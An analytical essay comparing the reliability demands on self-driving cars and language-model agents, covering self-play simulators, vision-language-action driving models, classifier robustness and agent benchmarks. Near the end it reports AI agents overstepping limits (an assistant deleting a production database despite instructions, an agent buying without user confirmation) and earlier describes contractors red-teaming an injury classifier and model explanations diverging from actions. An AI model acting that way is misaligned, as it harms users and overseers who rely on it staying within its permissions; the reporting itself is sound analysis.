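The simulator leaves out two large parts of the task, the first of which is perception. Gigaflow gives the network the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, with some noise, and represents any stationary obstacle as a parked vehicle. A real car's sensors and software would have to tell apart a fallen branch, a plastic bag and a child crouching behind a bin. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that a working system would need a much more accurate model of sensing, and that realistic camera images would greatly increase the computing needed per kilometre. Early work on this includes *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), which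 applies self-play to systems in which one network turns sensor input into driving.

The other is the behaviour of real people. A policy trained only with copies of itself may develop habits that no other drivers share. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, because a policy that maximises its reward may act unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. In one failure of this kind in the Tartu experiments, the policy pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car controlled by CARLA, and both cars stopped, each waiting for the other to move.

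Human recordings can help here, and perhaps only a few are needed. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) combines self-play with a small amount of human data, and other teams penalise a policy for straying too far from how people drive. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play on a city's map to adapt a policy that already drives elsewhere, so a company would not have to record human drivers in every new place. These methods reduce the need for human data, but someone still has to check on real streets that the resulting policy drives well around people.

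Small physical differences can also make a driving policy fail. The Tartu researchers randomly varied how strongly each simulated car responded to steering and acceleration, by up to 10%, without giving the network these values. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a simulator where cars respond in a more complicated way. This tested transfer between two simulators, and a real car on a wet road responds differently from the cars in either one.

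Gigaflow's developers had to correct the simulated world as well as the driver. Once collisions became very rare, programming errors caused many of those that remained. Some cars were counted as leaving the road when they crossed gaps in the map less than a millimetre wide. The team repeatedly watched videos of the incidents, fixed the errors and trained again. Each improvement in reliability exposed a kind of failure that had been too rare to notice. The developers could remove a gap from a simulated road, but a car on a real street has to cope with whatever is there.

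## Whether language-trained models help with rare driving situations

Gigaflow's network never had to recognise a fallen branch or work out why a stranger was waving. Some developers now try to give cars this kind of understanding by starting from a model already trained on text and images. If cars fail in rare situations because their software lacks general understanding, such a model should fail much less often in them. If the obstacle is reliability itself, the model should do better on average, but the final gains in reliability should come as slowly as before.

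In their October 2025 conversation, Patel put the first view to Karpathy as an objection some people make to comparing AI agents with self-driving cars. On this view, much of the work on self-driving went into making perception reliable and giving cars enough common sense to handle situations slightly outside their training data. A car with common sense would understand someone waving at it from the road without being trained on that gesture, and developers now get this common sense from general models with almost no extra work. Deploying AI in a new field should then be like taking a self-driving car to a new city, which is difficult but does not take ten years.

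Karpathy did not know how much language training alone would help a model handle rare driving situations. He said that language models still make plenty of mistakes and that he did not expect "magical generalization completely out of the box". He added that a special-purpose skill like driving does not simply emerge from general training.

An example Karpathy gave earlier in the conversation supports the other side. At OpenAI he worked on an agent meant to learn to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse by trial and error, but its rewards were too rare for it to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, which already represent much of the knowledge the agent needs. General training can therefore make it possible to learn a task that could not be learned before. But an agent that has begun to work may have only its first nine of reliability, and Karpathy's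 remark about mistakes applies to all the later nines.

### How to test the two views

Suppose that a share r of a car's failures happens because the software does not understand an unusual situation. The rest come from late reactions, faulty measurements and ordinary slips. If a language-trained model prevents a fraction g of the first group and leaves the others alone, the car gains

nines gained = −log₁₀(1 − g × r).

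If poor understanding causes half of all failures, preventing every one of those failures adds only 0.3 nines of reliability. To add a whole nine, the new model has to prevent 90% of all failures, so poor understanding must cause at least 90% of them.

The cleanest experiment would train the same network twice on the same driving data, starting once from weights learned from text and images and once from random weights. It would then compare the two in closed-loop tests on both rare and ordinary events. Most published comparisons change several things at once. Language-trained models tend to be much larger than other driving models, and their general training may have included millions of pictures of roads. They also take longer to respond, but this delay doesn't affect the results if the simulator pauses traffic while the model runs.

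Many experiments test only whether a model drives better when it writes down its reasoning first. The versions with and without written reasoning usually start from the same pretrained network, so comparing them shows little about how much the pretraining helps.

### From camera images to a path

A vision-language-action model is a network trained first on text and images, then to output movements. Waymo's EMMA (2024) was an early example for driving. According to *DynVLA* (2026), EMMA turned several driving tasks into language and could explain its reasoning alongside its planned path. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) reports that EMMA expressed movements in the same tokens it used for words.

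The model NVIDIA describes in *Alpamayo-R1* has a different output. In the main experiments, it received images from two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto. An image encoder turns each image into 160 tokens. These go into a vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason, together with the car's recent movements and sometimes a route instruction. NVIDIA had already trained Cosmos-Reason on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video to teach it how the physical world behaves. Cosmos-Reason writes a short explanation, for instance that the car is stopping because two other cars reached the junction first. A smaller network, the action expert, then uses Cosmos-Reason's internal state to produce the car's path.

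The action expert uses a technique called flow matching. In training, it receives a mixture of a human driver's real controls, a, and random noise, ε:

a_t = t × a + (1 − t) × ε, with t between 0 and 1.

It learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the driver's controls. On the road it starts from pure noise and takes five steps, each moving a fifth of the way in the predicted direction. The result is a list of accelerations and curvatures, which simple physics converts into positions. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres a second and braking at 2 metres per second squared slows to 9.8 metres a second in a tenth of a second. Different starting noise gives different possible paths.

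NVIDIA compared flow matching with a version that produced the path as a few tokens, one after another. Flow matching reduced the error on recorded drives by only 5%, but in simulation it increased the distance between incidents that were the car's fault from 0.59 to 1.27 kilometres. This fits Simchowitz and colleagues' finding that diffusion, a close relative of flow matching, makes imitation less fragile when steering is continuous. In this respect, the methods that work for text had to be changed to work well for driving.

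### What pretraining adds

The clearest comparisons between networks with and without pretraining come from robot arms. *VLM4VLA* (2026) trained three vision-language models to control a robot, then repeated the training from random settings. In a test of up to five tasks in a row, the pretrained models completed 3.5 to 4.1 on average, and the versions without pretraining completed 1.1 to 1.8. In a second test, the success rate was about half with pretraining and about a sixth without it. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) likewise found that removing pretraining lowered performance by more than 20% on every benchmark.

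These large effects support Patel's argument that general models help with physical tasks, but they are much smaller when measured in nines. In the second test, the failure rate fell from about 84% to about 50%. That is a gain of between 0.2 and 0.3 nines, and it leaves the robot short of its first nine. Results from a robot that fails half the time are weak evidence about a car that must go hundreds of thousands of miles between crashes.

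Robot researchers also have far less data than car companies. A network with billions of parameters is likely to memorise a small dataset if it is trained from scratch. Even the traffic model of Wang and colleagues, with 11.6 million parameters, began to memorise its training data. Pretraining partly makes up for missing data, so it may help a company with millions of hours of driving data less. Wang and colleagues trained their models from scratch on recorded traffic, which shows that a developer can use the methods of language modelling without using a model trained on text.

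General knowledge also needs careful adaptation. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* found that robots did better when researchers adapted the vision-language model through a small set of added parameters than when they retrained the whole network. Retraining the whole network can overwrite what the model knew. In driving, *DriveWorld-VLA* (2026) got its best results when the vision-language model received extra training on driving data and continued to update as it learned to drive. Freezing the model or skipping the extra training made the results worse. Every version had already learned from text and images, so this experiment measures the effect of adaptation, not of the original pretraining.

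NVIDIA's comparisons of network size don't isolate the effect of size. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that a version with 7 billion parameters had an 11% smaller path error than one with 0.5 billion. But the larger version started from a complete vision-language model, while the smaller one joined a language model to a separately trained image network. More training data had a similar effect. When NVIDIA increased the training set from 100,000 to 2 million video clips, the small model's error fell by 14%, with nearly all of that improvement reached by 500,000 clips. When a language-trained model beats an older driving model, any of these differences may be the reason.

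### Does it help to write down the reasons?

NVIDIA tested written reasoning more carefully. It prepared 700,000 clips that each show a clear driving decision, and labelled each clip with the decision and its causes. The labels could mention only what was visible before the decision, so that the model would not learn to give reasons that depend on later events. NVIDIA then trained one version of the model to output only a path and another to write the reasons before the path. The table compares the two versions. Path error is the average distance, over six seconds, between the human driver's path and the closest of six predicted paths.

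| Test | Path only | With written reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path error, general test scenes | 0.834 m | 0.794 m | −5% |
| Path error, difficult scenes | 0.994 m | 0.868 m | −13% |
| Simulated drives that left the road | 17% | 11% | −35% |
| Simulated drives with a near-collision | 4% | 3% | −25% |
| Distance between incidents in simulation | 0.38 km | 0.50 km | +32% |
| The same, counting only near-collisions that were the car's fault | 0.86 km | 0.87 km | +1% |

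The gain on recorded drives is larger in difficult scenes, as expected under the general-understanding view. *AdaThinkDrive* (2025) similarly concluded that written reasoning helps mainly in complex scenes and may add little in simple ones, so it trains its model to reason selectively. Model size also matters. When the models in NVIDIA's experiment were not given the route, reasoning reduced path error by less than 2% with 0.5 billion parameters and by 7% with 3 billion.

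The simulated drives give weaker support. With only 75 scenes of 20 seconds each, the difference in near-collisions amounts to less than one scene, well within the margin of error. The distance between incidents that were the car's fault did not change. The clearest improvement was a 35% cut in failures to stay on the road, which is about a fifth of a nine of reliability. People who think rare cases need general intelligence are usually thinking of the need to understand other road users' intentions. The simulator could hardly test this understanding, because its other vehicles do not react to the car.

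*Alpamayo-R1* notes that Poutine, a model that writes out its reasoning, won Waymo's 2025 challenge for camera-based driving, and attributes Poutine's strength in rare situations to reasoning and reinforcement learning. The contest result cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning, because the entries differ from one another in many ways.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) found almost no benefit from written reasoning. They built a set of about 50,000 driving examples from which they could remove one kind of information at a time, and trained several vision-language models on it. Removing the written reasoning barely changed the planning scores, but removing the car's speed, recent movements and route lowered them sharply. A version that received no images and wrote no reasoning scored at least as well as the full model. The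 researchers concluded that the models plan mainly by extending the car's recent movements, and that the reasoning is a by-product.

The blind version's success also casts doubt on the test. A model without images can't see a pedestrian to avoid one, so if it gets a good score, the score depends very little on rare events. Song and colleagues deliberately included many turns and crowded crossings, but a car's recent movements may still be enough to predict most of what a human driver did next. Their result shows that a model can produce a sensible explanation and a good path without basing either on the other, though it doesn't rule out a benefit in the few cases where the car's recent movements mislead.

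### When the explanation and the driving disagree

NVIDIA found that the model's explanation matched its planned path in 62% of cases after the first round of training, counting any explanation that the checking program could not interpret as a mismatch. At one stop sign, the explanation correctly described stopping and then accelerating, but the planned path left the car stopped.

The company then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and earns rewards for good ones. The company added the rewards one at a time.

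| Training | Quality of explanation (out of 5) | Explanation matches path | Near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Reward for good explanations | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Reward for matching the path added | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Reward for safe paths added | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only good explanations, the model's explanations improved, but its paths matched them less often. Most of the fall in near-collisions came when NVIDIA rewarded safe paths directly. If faulty reasoning had been the main cause of danger, the first two rewards should have helped more. Song and colleagues had also tried reinforcement learning, but it did not restore the link between reasoning and planning. They rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and correct formatting, none of which requires the plan to follow from the reasoning.

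Even a perfect match between a model's explanation and its path would not prove that the reasoning guides the car, since the model could choose the path first and then write an explanation to fit. *VLADriveBench* (2026) says it is unclear whether reasoning shapes the action or merely accompanies it, and proposes closed-loop tests to find out. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* avoids part of the problem by taking its explanations from the internal state of the planning program that produced the path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that strong reasoning about images does not guarantee safe control. It argues that researchers should judge these models by whether language leads to safer plans and better recovery rather than by how convincing the explanations are.

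*Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) replaces written reasoning with internal tokens that stand for possible actions and their possible outcomes. Its model drove more successfully than a version that reasoned in text. If other teams confirm this, a car in an unusual situation may benefit from time to predict the consequences of each action, rather than from reasoning in language. A developer could provide that without relying much on a model's knowledge of text.

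### Teacher models and models small enough to drive

Written reasoning slows planning. Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to plan with reasoning, including 70 to write 40 tokens, and 29 milliseconds when it produced only a path. A fairer comparison would let the path-only version use the extra 70 milliseconds to run a larger network or consider more candidate paths. Other models are much slower. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) reports that AutoVLA took 9.3 seconds when it wrote its path as text and 1.3 seconds in its fastest version. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 125 metres during the longer delay and 18 metres during the shorter one.

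One solution is to use a large model to train smaller ones. Alpamayo 1, which NVIDIA released in January 2026, combines a vision-language model of 8.2 billion parameters with an action expert of 2.3 billion. IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) reports that NVIDIA did not intend it to run in a car. Developers use it to train smaller models or label driving data.

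Its successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and can use seven cameras. NVIDIA reports that it came first among 37 models on LingoQA, a test of questions about road scenes, 17 points ahead of a general model with 72 billion parameters. In 913 simulated scenes, its driving score was 1.50. If NVIDIA still defines the score as it did for Alpamayo-R1, the model drove an average of 1.5 kilometres between near-collisions or departures from the road. This is not a crash rate, because a near-collision is much less serious than a crash and simulated scenes can be harder than ordinary driving. But it shows that a model can lead others in answering questions about traffic and still drive unreliably.

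Alpamayo 2 Edge, the version meant for cars, is built on a 2-billion-parameter network and writes out its reasoning only when needed. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports a delay of 160 to 190 milliseconds on the company's car computer, during which a car at 30 miles an hour travels at most about 2.5 metres. Practice in a closed-loop simulator improved the model's driving score by 48.9% over the best version without such practice. These are NVIDIA's own figures, and they suggest that a model already trained on text, images and recorded driving can still gain a lot from practising on its own mistakes.

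### Is the long tail "AGI-complete"?

jacob_cannell's suggestion that the rarest situations are AGI-complete would explain why language-trained models help only a little so far: they would not yet be general enough. Computer scientists call a problem complete for a class if a method for solving it would also solve every other problem in the class. Taken literally, the claim would mean that anyone who had mastered driving could use the result to automate every other kind of intellectual work. Most people who use the phrase mean something weaker, that only software with general intelligence could handle every situation a driver meets.

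A system would refute the weaker claim if it drove as safely as people do, wherever and whenever they drive, without human help, but plainly could not do most intellectual work. Waymo's service meets part of this description and shows that a company can run driverless taxis in a limited domain without AGI. Nobody has yet shown that a system without AGI can drive at Level 5.

Limiting where and in what weather its cars drive explains only part of Waymo's success. A company can avoid some roads and some weather, but every city has careless pedestrians, road works and badly parked lorries. If Waymo's 500,000 weekly trips average five miles and a car meets something unusual every 100 miles (both distances are assumed), its cars meet 25,000 unusual events a week. In each case, the software handles the event, the car stops and waits, or someone in a remote centre helps. Only the cases the software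 handles count against the claim that rare events need general intelligence.

Karpathy suspected that people do a good deal of this work. He told Patel that, in some sense, companies have moved the driver out of sight rather than removed them, and he guessed that Waymo avoids places with a poor mobile signal. He then admitted that he knew nothing about Waymo's system and was "just making stuff up", so his remarks are a reason to ask for figures rather than evidence.

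The most informative figure would be how often remote staff make a judgment that the software could not. If they did so once every 1,000 miles, the software and its cautious stops would be handling nine in ten of the odd events in the example. If the distance between these judgments kept growing while the models in the cars stayed small and specialised, the AGI-complete claim would become hard to defend. The claim would gain support if that distance stopped growing no matter how much driving data the company added, then grew again when the company installed a more general model.

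People who believe some driving situations need general intelligence should also say in advance which ones. Otherwise, whenever a car learns to handle a school bus or a police officer's signals, they can say that case never needed it. ChristianKl already narrowed the range of situations by replying to kraemahz that drivers have only a few seconds for most decisions. The explanations that helped Alpamayo-R1 in difficult scenes were about 40 tokens (roughly 30 words) long, so the reasoning it needed there was short, although it drew on a network with broad general training.

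Teacher models make it harder to say whether self-driving requires general intelligence. A large general model might work out how to handle a rare event and label thousands of examples, which could then train a network small enough to run in a car. The car would depend on general intelligence during development but not on the road. It would still fail in situations that neither the teacher model nor the engineers had anticipated, and only driving in ordinary traffic can show how often those occur.

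## Language models held to a high reliability bar

If a high safety bar is the main obstacle for driverless cars, language models should struggle too wherever people demand similar reliability. Razied predicted this in 2022, saying that 99.999% robustness would be "ridiculously hard" for a language model too. Researchers have since measured how far language models fall short of that figure, and companies have had to decide whether to release them anyway.

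### Predicting text has no safety bar

Nobody is harmed when a language model gives the next token too low a probability, and people are bad at the task too. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess each next token in random passages of web text, showing them the right answer after each guess. The players made 18,530 guesses in all. On average they were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 scored 56% on the same text. A model with 125 million parameters, about 1,400 times smaller than GPT-3, beat every player. Practice hardly helped, since seven people who each spent about five hours making more than 500 guesses still scored between 26% and 32%.

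Some of the gap came from the unfamiliar way the models divide text into tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, people came much closer to the models.

Developers train models to give probabilities, which a single guess does not test, so the researchers ran a second experiment. They showed 54 people a passage and two tokens, one from the original text and one generated by a small language model. Participants chose among 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given token was the real one, and the researchers used these answers to estimate the participants' average loss. GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, had a lower loss than the participants. The estimate of human loss is rough because it rests on only 120 passages, some participants found the scoring confusing, and people are poor at giving well-calibrated probabilities. *The pitfalls of next-token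 prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have done better because they store more general knowledge than a person can.

GPT-3 still guessed wrongly 44% of the time, which is only 0.36 nines. A model can therefore predict text better than people do with less than one nine of reliability, whereas a car needs at least five nines per mile to match human drivers. Skill at prediction also doesn't make a product reliable. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that people write more coherently than GPT-2 although they predict text less well, because a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh them all.

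### The test behind 99.997%

Vance's figure of 99.997% for Redwood Research's models probably comes from an experiment on filtering stories. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues treated any physical injury to a character as a catastrophe. One language model continued fan-fiction stories by a sentence, and a second model, the classifier, blocked sentences in which someone seemed to be injured. The team tested four versions of the classifier on 100,033 story snippets that people had labelled. Three versions missed two injuries each, and the fourth missed three, which is a success rate of 99.997%.

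Only 2,447 of the snippets contained an injury, so the classifier could miss an injury only in those. It missed two, a success rate of 99.92%, or about three nines. With so few misses the true rate is uncertain, and at 95% confidence the test shows only that it is at least 99.7%. Vance's figure for drivers includes every harmless decision, so the fairer comparison is the classifier's 99.997% across all snippets. The success rate on injury snippets better measures how well the classifier recognised danger.

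The final version of the classifier achieved this by blocking any sentence to which it gave more than a 0.18% chance of containing an injury, which meant rejecting about a quarter of the harmless snippets. The extra reliability did almost no damage to the stories, because the first model could write another sentence whenever one was rejected. Readers who compared filtered and unfiltered continuations preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A car that rejected a quarter of its safe manoeuvres would annoy its passengers and obstruct traffic.

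Ziegler and colleagues also searched for failures by paying contractors to write injuries that the classifier would miss. They trained the classifier on the results and repeated the process. A contractor with a special editing tool needed 13 minutes to defeat the original classifier and 26 minutes to defeat the final one. On ordinary stories the two versions missed the same number of injuries, so the standard test showed neither the improvement nor that a determined person could still find a failure in under half an hour. A public chatbot has many users determined to make it fail, and a self-driving car would face similar people if the robbers and paint-throwers kraemahz describes became common.

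### Easy questions

Test designers often assume that a model scoring 95% on an easy test has mastered it and that the remaining errors are faults in the answer key. gwern objected to Vance's use of MNIST on the same grounds. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, using 15 older tests that ranged from school arithmetic to questions about pictures. They gave the questions to several models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected the answer key where it was wrong and removed questions that made no sense.

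The objection was largely right. Faulty questions and answers caused more than half of the apparent errors on most of the tests, including 77% of those on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems. But nearly every model still made real mistakes. In one question, someone stirred coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink", and most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

The best of the 24 models, OpenAI's o1, had an average error rate of 0.75%, or 2.1 nines. It answered every question correctly in ten of the 15 tests. Those ten contain 1,851 questions, so by the rule of three, a perfect score on all of them supports a claim of only 99.84% reliability. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. But the tests are far too small to demonstrate Razied's five nines for any model, and a larger test would need an answer key that is at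 least 99.999% accurate.

Some of the errors followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. A version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that a school trip needed 737 buses, then rounded the answer up to 738. It made this mistake in about a fifth of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. A user whose work involves many such questions will see a far higher error rate than the model's average, just as a self-driving car's failure rate depends on which streets it drives.

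### Succeeding every time

Agents take many steps to finish a job, so they have more chances to go wrong than a model that answers a single question. Researchers can test an agent's reliability by giving it the same task k times and counting a success only if all k attempts succeed. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its attempts. If every attempt at every task has an independent 90% chance of success, the agent will complete all five of five attempts on about 59% of tasks (0.9⁵). If it always completes 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest, it will do so on 90%. Repeating each task therefore helps distinguish occasional slips from tasks the agent can't do.

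In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, five times each. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made the software tools fail at random, and asked the agents how confident they were. Over 24 months of releases, the agents became much more accurate, but their overall reliability score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on the research tasks.

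That score measures something other than the failure rate. One of its components gives each task a consistency of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Five successes or five failures both score 1, while four successes out of five score 0.36. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now completes it four times in five has become more useful and less consistent. This may be part of the reason why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, though Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem. The slow rise in the reliability score does not mean that agents fail as often as they did in 2024.

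Failure rates are still high. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, one of the newer OpenAI models in the study, lists accuracies of 62.8% and 79.5% on the two sets of tasks, or 0.4 and 0.7 nines. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Most agent failures are far from catastrophic, though, and on the airline tasks the newest models seldom broke rules in ways that could do serious harm. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

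Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the request. On the research tasks, newer models were no better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the most recent were worse. Agents need this ability so that they can ask for help at the right moment, much as a self-driving car has to detect when it should slow down.

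### How reliability falls with the length of a task

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The agents attempt more than a hundred software tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits a curve of success against task length and reads both the 50% and 80% horizons from it.

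METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the tasks language models can complete with 80% reliability are four to six times shorter than those they can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take humans. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the lengths were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%.

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If the earlier ratio still holds, the model's 80% horizon is roughly three or four hours.

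Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for this pattern. Suppose a long task is a chain of small ones, any of which can ruin the whole, and the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon, which acts like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the longest task it can complete with probability p, set S(t) equal to p and solve for t:

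t = h × ln p / ln 0.5.

For an agent with a 16-hour half-life, the formula gives a task length of 5.2 hours at 80% reliability and 14 minutes at 99%. Each additional nine divides the length by ten, so at Razied's 99.999% the agent could handle only tasks that take a person 0.8 seconds.

### How fast agents gain nines

The model also predicts how quickly agents should gain nines. On a short task, doubling the half-life roughly halves the failure rate, so each nine, a tenfold cut in the failure rate, takes about 3.3 doublings. METR's paper estimated the doubling time at about seven months, and Ord concluded that each nine would take about two years. Karpathy's recollection of Tesla's progress implies between 1.7 and 2.5 years per nine, so by this estimate neither self-driving nor language-model agents were clearly harder to improve.

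Agents have improved faster since then. The best 50% horizon rose from 59 minutes to at least 16 hours in about a year, which is four doublings, or just over three if the true horizon was 8.5 hours. At that pace, adding a nine of reliability takes 10 to 13 months. This is weak evidence that language products gain nines faster than cars did, as we would expect if driving is harder. It is weak because METR changed its set of tasks in the meantime, and because the calculation applies Ord's formula far outside the range where anyone has tested it. In 2025, METR had too little data to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

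### Why extrapolation to driving-grade rates is unsafe

Several curves fit the existing data about equally well but give very different predictions at high reliability. METR uses a logistic curve, which in terms of t is S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Other researchers have fitted Weibull curves, which raise t/h in Ord's formula to a power κ. When κ is below 1, the agent's risk of failure appears to fall as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Hamilton found a κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. The table gives the longest task that an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could handle under each curve.

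| Curve | 80% success | 99% success | 99.999% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk (Ord's formula) | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
| METR's curve, with an 80% horizon a quarter as long as the 50% one | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 0.6 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 4.5 hours | 9 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 0.0005 seconds |

The longest and shortest estimates of task length differ by a factor of about two at 80% reliability and about 1,700 at 99.999%. A forecast of when agents will reach driving-grade reliability therefore depends mostly on which curve the forecaster chose. Task lengths under a second also mean little for work that takes people minutes or hours.

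Ord has since changed his mind about the constant risk. Zhao quotes him as concluding in 2026 that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". But Zhao shows that the curves are not enough to settle this either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For example, if an agent had a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half (invented figures), it would fail 27% of one-hour tasks. Judging by its success on 8-hour and 16-hour tasks, though, it would seem to fail only about 4% of the time in each extra hour. The risk would appear to decline, even though it stayed constant on every task, because almost all the longer tasks the agent completed were of the easier kind.

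Ord raised the same possibility in 2025 to explain why people do better on long tasks than his formula predicts. In METR's data, people had about a 50% success rate at 1.5 hours and still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant risk of failure would give a 0.4% success rate (Ord gives 6.25%, the figure for four half-lives). People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the group may have included some people much more skilled than others.

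Repeated runs can also help show whether an agent's risk of failure is constant within each task. If it is, succeeding four times at a task of length t is as likely as succeeding once at a task of length 4t, even when tasks differ in difficulty. The horizon for four successes in a row should therefore be a quarter of the horizon for one success. Zhao cites a finding by Merlet Echavarría that it is shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. Zhao's own analysis of METR's earlier data is also evidence against a constant or falling risk for the five leading models, although the result for later data depends on how METR obtained the human times.

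So an agent's risk of failure may rise during a task, or human working time may be a poor measure of how hard a task is for an agent. If the second is true, many failures are specific to particular tasks. In METR's data, the agent always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, compared with about 60% expected if attempts at equally hard tasks were independent. Rerunning GPT-3 when it produces nonsense, as Razied suggests, helps only with occasional errors. Tasks that an agent fails every time resemble the long tail in driving, where a car that misinterprets an unusual junction may fail there whenever it returns.

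A test also can't measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 if it is wrong more often than the agent. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the remaining 24.

### Uses with costly mistakes and no check

Vance's work on the McDonald's drive-through shows how a company can meet an extremely high bar without a reliable model. The system could speak only pre-approved lines, so it could not make offensive remarks however bad the model was. The only mistakes left were ones a customer could correct at the window, such as a wrong order.

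McDonald's could hardly have relied on testing instead. Vance estimated the rate for human staff at one incident in 2.5 billion customers. To show with 95% confidence that a freely speaking model matched that rate, McDonald's would have had to serve 7.5 billion customers without an incident, which takes the whole chain 107 days. Limiting the system to fixed dialogue is like limiting a self-driving car to a narrow operational design domain. The project predates ChatGPT, so it illustrates how high the bar can be but is little evidence of what newer models could do.

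Other organisations put unreliable systems into use and found the failures later. Rabanser and colleagues describe three cases:

- In 2025 an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data behind a working product, after its instructions had forbidden this.
- In the same year OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, bought something without getting the user's confirmation.
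- A chatbot that New York City's government provided for businesses gave them illegal advice, as reporters found in 2024.

These cases support Razied's claim that robustness is difficult, since all three systems came from organisations that had judged them good enough to release. They do not give a failure rate, because nobody has published how many tasks the same systems completed safely. They also count against the idea that a high bar always delays language products, because each product was held to a high bar only after it was in use.

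Users care about reliability even where nothing forces companies to provide it. Anthropic found in a study of more than 80,000 people, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, that the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of checking its answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* argues that the leading models are now so close in ability that companies increasingly have to compete on cost, reliability and practical usefulness.

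### An easier task or a cheaper check?

Programmers adopted AI coding assistants quickly, although the assistants make many mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues say this is because a human reviews the code before it takes effect. They write that an agent which succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

A short calculation shows how little reliability an assistant needs. Suppose a job takes a person w hours, checking the agent's work takes v hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes every failed job, the average time per job is

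v + (1 − p) × w.

An agent saves time on average whenever v, the time needed to check its work, is less than p × w, its success rate times the time a person would take to do the job. If an agent completes a 16-hour job half the time, which is only 0.3 nines of reliability, and its work takes two hours to check, a person who checks the work and redoes the failed jobs spends an average of ten hours per job, saving six.

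The calculation assumes that the check catches every failure, but even imperfect checks can add nines. If automated tests catch 90% of an agent's errors and a reviewer catches 90% of the rest, one error in a hundred gets through. Work from an agent that is 90% reliable then becomes 99.9% reliable, going from one nine to three. The gain is smaller if the tests and the reviewer tend to miss the same errors, as a camera-based system may miss the same pedestrian in successive images. People also depend on such checks. One reader of *Humans are very reliable agents* noted that people make errors all the time, but that institutions add safeguards so that one person's slip does not become a catastrophe.

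Supervised driving also relies on a person to check the software, but the checking takes far more effort. The person has to watch for the whole journey, so v equals w and the software saves no time however good it is. The supervisor may also have only a second to notice and correct a mistake, whereas a reviewer can find a fault in code days after it was written. Coding assistants could therefore become popular with a success rate that would be useless in a driverless car. Their popularity shows that their work is easy to check, which is compatible with the two tasks being about equally hard.

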